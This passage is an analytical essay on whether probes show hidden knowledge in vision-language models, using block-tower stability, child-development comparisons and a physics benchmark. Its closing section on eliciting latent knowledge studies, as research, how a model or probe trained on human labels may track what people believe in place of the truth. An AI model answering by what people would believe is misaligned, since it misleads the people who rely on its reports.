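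Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, drawing on how psychologists compare minds. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone concludes that they know about gravity and that poor motor control hides this knowledge. The opposite case is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Researchers taught him sign language because chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech. He learned some signs but no grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the competence.

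Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- **Give machines human limits.** Some tiny changes to an image fool a vision network but are invisible to people. When researchers passed the images through a model of the retina first, the changes needed to fool the networks became visible, and they fooled people too under brief exposures.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** A network labelled a pattern of meaningless noise "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the network's own list of labels agreed with it more often than chance.
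- **Adapt the task to each.** People recognise objects in small patches of a picture until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but they showed the same collapse once researchers used patches chosen for networks.

Some differences remain after such adjustments. Nine image networks trained on abstract visual puzzles solved many of them but performed at or near chance when the task was to classify two shapes as the same or different. Firestone argues that neither the answer format nor human limitations can explain this failure, so the networks probably lack the ability.

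The fourth step of the argument needs a performance constraint that hides the skill and that experimenters can remove without teaching the model that skill. Examples are a preference for "Yes", which calibration can correct, and an unfamiliar answer format, which a clearer prompt can address. If the model then judges towers well, it already had the skill.

A probe, by contrast, learns from hundreds of labelled towers how to turn a hidden state into a verdict, which may be the very skill the model is being tested for. Someone who knows no Mandarin still hears the sounds, so a classifier trained on signals from that person's auditory nerve could presumably learn to recognise Mandarin words, but the listener still wouldn't understand them. For a VLM, the closest counterpart to a baby's longer look is the margin between the output scores for "Yes" and "No", because the model produces that margin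 without a probe.

The defender might answer that this sets the bar too high, since people are not reliable judges of towers either. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against anthropofabulation, the bias of measuring machines by an inflated idea of human ability. That warning applies here, so a model can count as competent without a perfect score. But the model must make the judgment itself, and we can't tell from a probe's score whether it does.

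### What children's hands show

Children offer a comparison that better supports the idea of hidden knowledge. In one task, an experimenter lays out two equal rows of checkers, spreads one row out, and asks whether the rows still have the same number. *Gestures can help children learn mathematics* (Seccia and Goldin-Meadow, 2024) describes a child who says that the spread-out row has more because "you moved them". As he says this, he points to the first checker in each row, then the second in each, and so on. Pairing the checkers in this way is an important step towards the right answer.

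Church and Goldin-Meadow (1986) studied such mismatches between gesture and speech in children who had not yet mastered tasks of this type. *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?* (Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow, 1992) describes children who produce many mismatches as particularly ready to benefit from instruction. Studies usually find that these children are more likely to improve, not that they learn faster. In a task closer to block towers, children balanced wooden beams on a support. About a third of them produced mismatches, such as explaining that a beam balances because it is in the middle while gesturing to indicate weight at one end. These children were also more likely to learn to balance beams with unequal ends.

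The children are like the tower models in that their usual answers understate how close they are to the right ones, and a little teaching reveals this. But a gesture is something the child does while explaining an answer, whereas the image tokens in the tower study are the same whatever the question is. Adults can also read many of the gestures without special training, while a probe has to be trained on labelled examples.

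The more important difference is that mismatches predict which children will improve, whereas probe scores don't seem to predict which models will. In Qwen3-VL-8B, stability was about as decodable before training as after it. The relearning test used the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the same was true of that model, probe scores would have been high for both the base model, which learned slowly, and the versions that learned quickly.

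*Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) discusses two requirements for a test of readiness to learn, both taken from the psychologist Charles Brainerd. First, researchers must measure improvement instead of the final score, because children who start out knowing more tend to finish ahead. When Brainerd reanalysed many earlier studies this way, children classed as partway to understanding had made no more progress than the others. Second, the measure that identifies the ready children must differ from the one that measures their learning, or the reasoning becomes circular.

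The tower experiment meets the first requirement reasonably well. Training on the top cube had not improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stability judgments before the extra steps, although it had given the model practice with the same kind of pictures. The experiment does worse on the second requirement, because the fast learning is the only sign of readiness. A better test would predict from the hidden states which versions of a model will learn fastest, and then train them all.

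Children whose speech and gestures express two different wrong strategies are also more likely to improve. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues suggest that mismatches between speech and gesture come from holding two beliefs about a problem at once, which marks a period of change. A child can therefore be ready to learn without hidden knowledge of the right answer, and the same may be true of a model that learns quickly.

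### Seeing the tower and predicting the fall

Knowing that the top cube of a tower sits 6 cm off centre is knowledge of the scene, while knowing that a cube 10 cm wide will fall from there is knowledge of physics. A probe for stability cannot separate the two in towers with one displaced cube, because that cube's visible position determines the stability label.

Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, tried to separate perception from prediction with a benchmark of simulated scenes. Some questions ask about the current state, such as which object is larger, and others ask what will happen next. To see whether poor perception explained the poor predictions, they selected the cases in which the models had answered all the relevant perception questions correctly. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between prediction accuracy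 in these cases and overall prediction accuracy.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Qwen2-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −1.09 | −0.52 | −0.62 | +0.36 |
| Sliding | +1.67 | +4.02 | +1.36 | +1.15 |
| Dropping | +3.55 | +1.50 | +1.94 | +2.95 |

These changes are very small. If a model saw 70% of scenes correctly, predicted perfectly in those scenes, and guessed among four options in the rest, it would score 77.5% overall and 100% on the selected cases, a rise of 22.5 points. The tested models showed no such rise, and Gao and colleagues conclude that they lack the physical knowledge to simulate how objects interact. An inability to express the answer probably doesn't explain the result, since the models could answer the perception questions about the same scenes.

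This is decent but inconclusive evidence that some failures come from missing knowledge. The wrong options often look very similar to the right one, and the same paper finds that the models are poor at fine visual distinctions, so a model might predict the outcome correctly and then fail to recognise it among the options. The perception questions may also have been too coarse to show whether a model had registered the exact speeds and positions that determine a collision. And a model that can state a fact when asked may not use it to answer a different question.

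Another of the paper's results suggests that any physical knowledge the models had was narrow. Qwen2-VL correctly predicted the outcome of dropping an object 95.3% of the time in one simulator and 59.2% in another, although gravity is the same in both. On small samples, newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 60% to 79% on the physics tasks where earlier models had scored 47% to 60%. These newer models are now also more than a year old, and the paper reports the comparison in the table only for the four earlier ones.

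For towers, researchers could test the two kinds of knowledge separately. They could describe a tower in words, giving the cubes' width and the top cube's offset, and ask whether it will stand. They could also show the picture and ask only for the offset as a fraction of the cube's width. If a model passes both tests but misjudges the pictured tower, it can do each step separately but fails to combine them. If it fails the test in words, it probably lacks the rule, and more information in its image tokens would not make up for that.

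### Five claims and the evidence for each

Saying which of several narrower claims the evidence supports is usually clearer than arguing about whether a model "knows" that a tower will fall.

| Claim about a piece of information | Evidence needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the picture | The picture determines the answer, or people or programs with nothing else get it right | A correct label from a simulator, which may depend on things the picture doesn't show |
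| Decodable | A stated kind of probe succeeds on new examples | A high score on the probe's training examples |
| Used | Changing the information in the hidden states changes the answer as predicted, and random changes do not | A high probe score, or attention to the right object |
| Reportable | The model states it correctly, and its answer follows changes in the picture | A plausible answer that the model would also give without the picture |
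| Transferable | The model applies it to a new task or kind of image without further training on that task or kind | A high score on the trained task |

One of these claims can be true even when an earlier one is false. A model can use information that a linear probe fails to decode, because its later layers are not linear. It can also use a quantity that it can't put into words.

Models can often report a quantity without transferring that ability to a related task. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to place a block after seeing three pictures that showed the results of two earlier moves. It learned to do this well but could not place the block from a single picture, and a model trained on single pictures failed at the three-picture version. Both tasks used the same reward and the same style of picture.

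It seems reasonable to call information "knowledge" if a model uses it and can transfer it to at least some new cases. How far it must transfer is partly a matter of convention. Most people would not qualify if they had to succeed on every kind of tower, but a model that fails when the number of pictures changes has probably learned something closer to a habit.

### Judging a model by its answers

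When the probe-text gap is large, a model's answers may be a poor guide to what it could soon do. An evaluator who tested only the base model's written answers would have concluded that it judged towers poorly, yet after training it was rarely wrong. Evaluators who want to know what a model might do after easy improvements should therefore try some, starting with calibration and worked examples in the prompt and ending with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a more direct test than a probe because the model has to produce the answers itself, but a probe takes less work and can show where the effort is worthwhile.

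The probe's score should not count as the model's ability. A probe attached to a camera can also judge these towers, so the score measures the probe and what it is attached to together. That combined score matters to anyone who can download an open model, because they can attach a probe and use the result whether or not the model knows anything about towers. People who can only send questions to a commercial chatbot can't attach a probe, so the written answers are the better measure for them.

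### Where nobody has the labels

AI safety researchers hope to find out what a model knows when people can't check its answers, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Probes seem well suited to this because they don't rely on what the model writes. But as Harding describes the method, researchers train a probe to predict the true labels. When nobody has those labels, they have to train it on cases that people can judge and hope that it also works on the others.

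A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is *s*, which is 1 if the tower will stand and −1 if it will fall. The second is *kc*, where *c* is 1 if the top cube covers the centre line and −1 if it doesn't, and *k* is the strength with which the state encodes this cue. If only the top cube is displaced in the training pictures, *s* and *c* are always equal, and a probe with weights β₁ and β₂ gives the score

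β₁*s* + β₂*kc* = (β₁ + *k*β₂)*s*

How well the probe fits depends only on the sum β₁ + *k*β₂. The penalty then selects the smallest weights that produce this sum, and these have the ratio β₁ : β₂ = 1 : *k*. On a new tower the score is therefore proportional to

*s* + *k*²*c*

If *k* is 2, the centre-line cue counts four times as much as actual stability, and the probe follows the cue whenever the two disagree. If *k* is one half, it follows stability. The relative size of the two numbers in the hidden state determines which one the probe follows, regardless of which one is true. If researchers had labelled towers of the new kind, they would notice at once that the probe was following the cue instead of stability, but without labels they would see only its confident predictions.

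In the cases that matter for safety, a probe meant to predict the truth may often learn to predict what a person would believe instead. If people label the training examples correctly, the two agree on every example, so the probe may learn either. Random labeling mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. In the 2025 tower study, a model fine-tuned on people's judgments still learned to predict real stability, presumably because many of their mistakes cancelled out. Mistakes that follow a consistent rule would not cancel out, since a probe can learn the rule.

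Interventions can show which of the two numbers affects the model's answers, but a model trained to satisfy people may base its answers on what they would believe. Testing the probe on many kinds of labelled pictures would show whether it relies on a cue such as the centre line, but not whether it tracks the truth or human judgment, because the two agree on every example that people label correctly.
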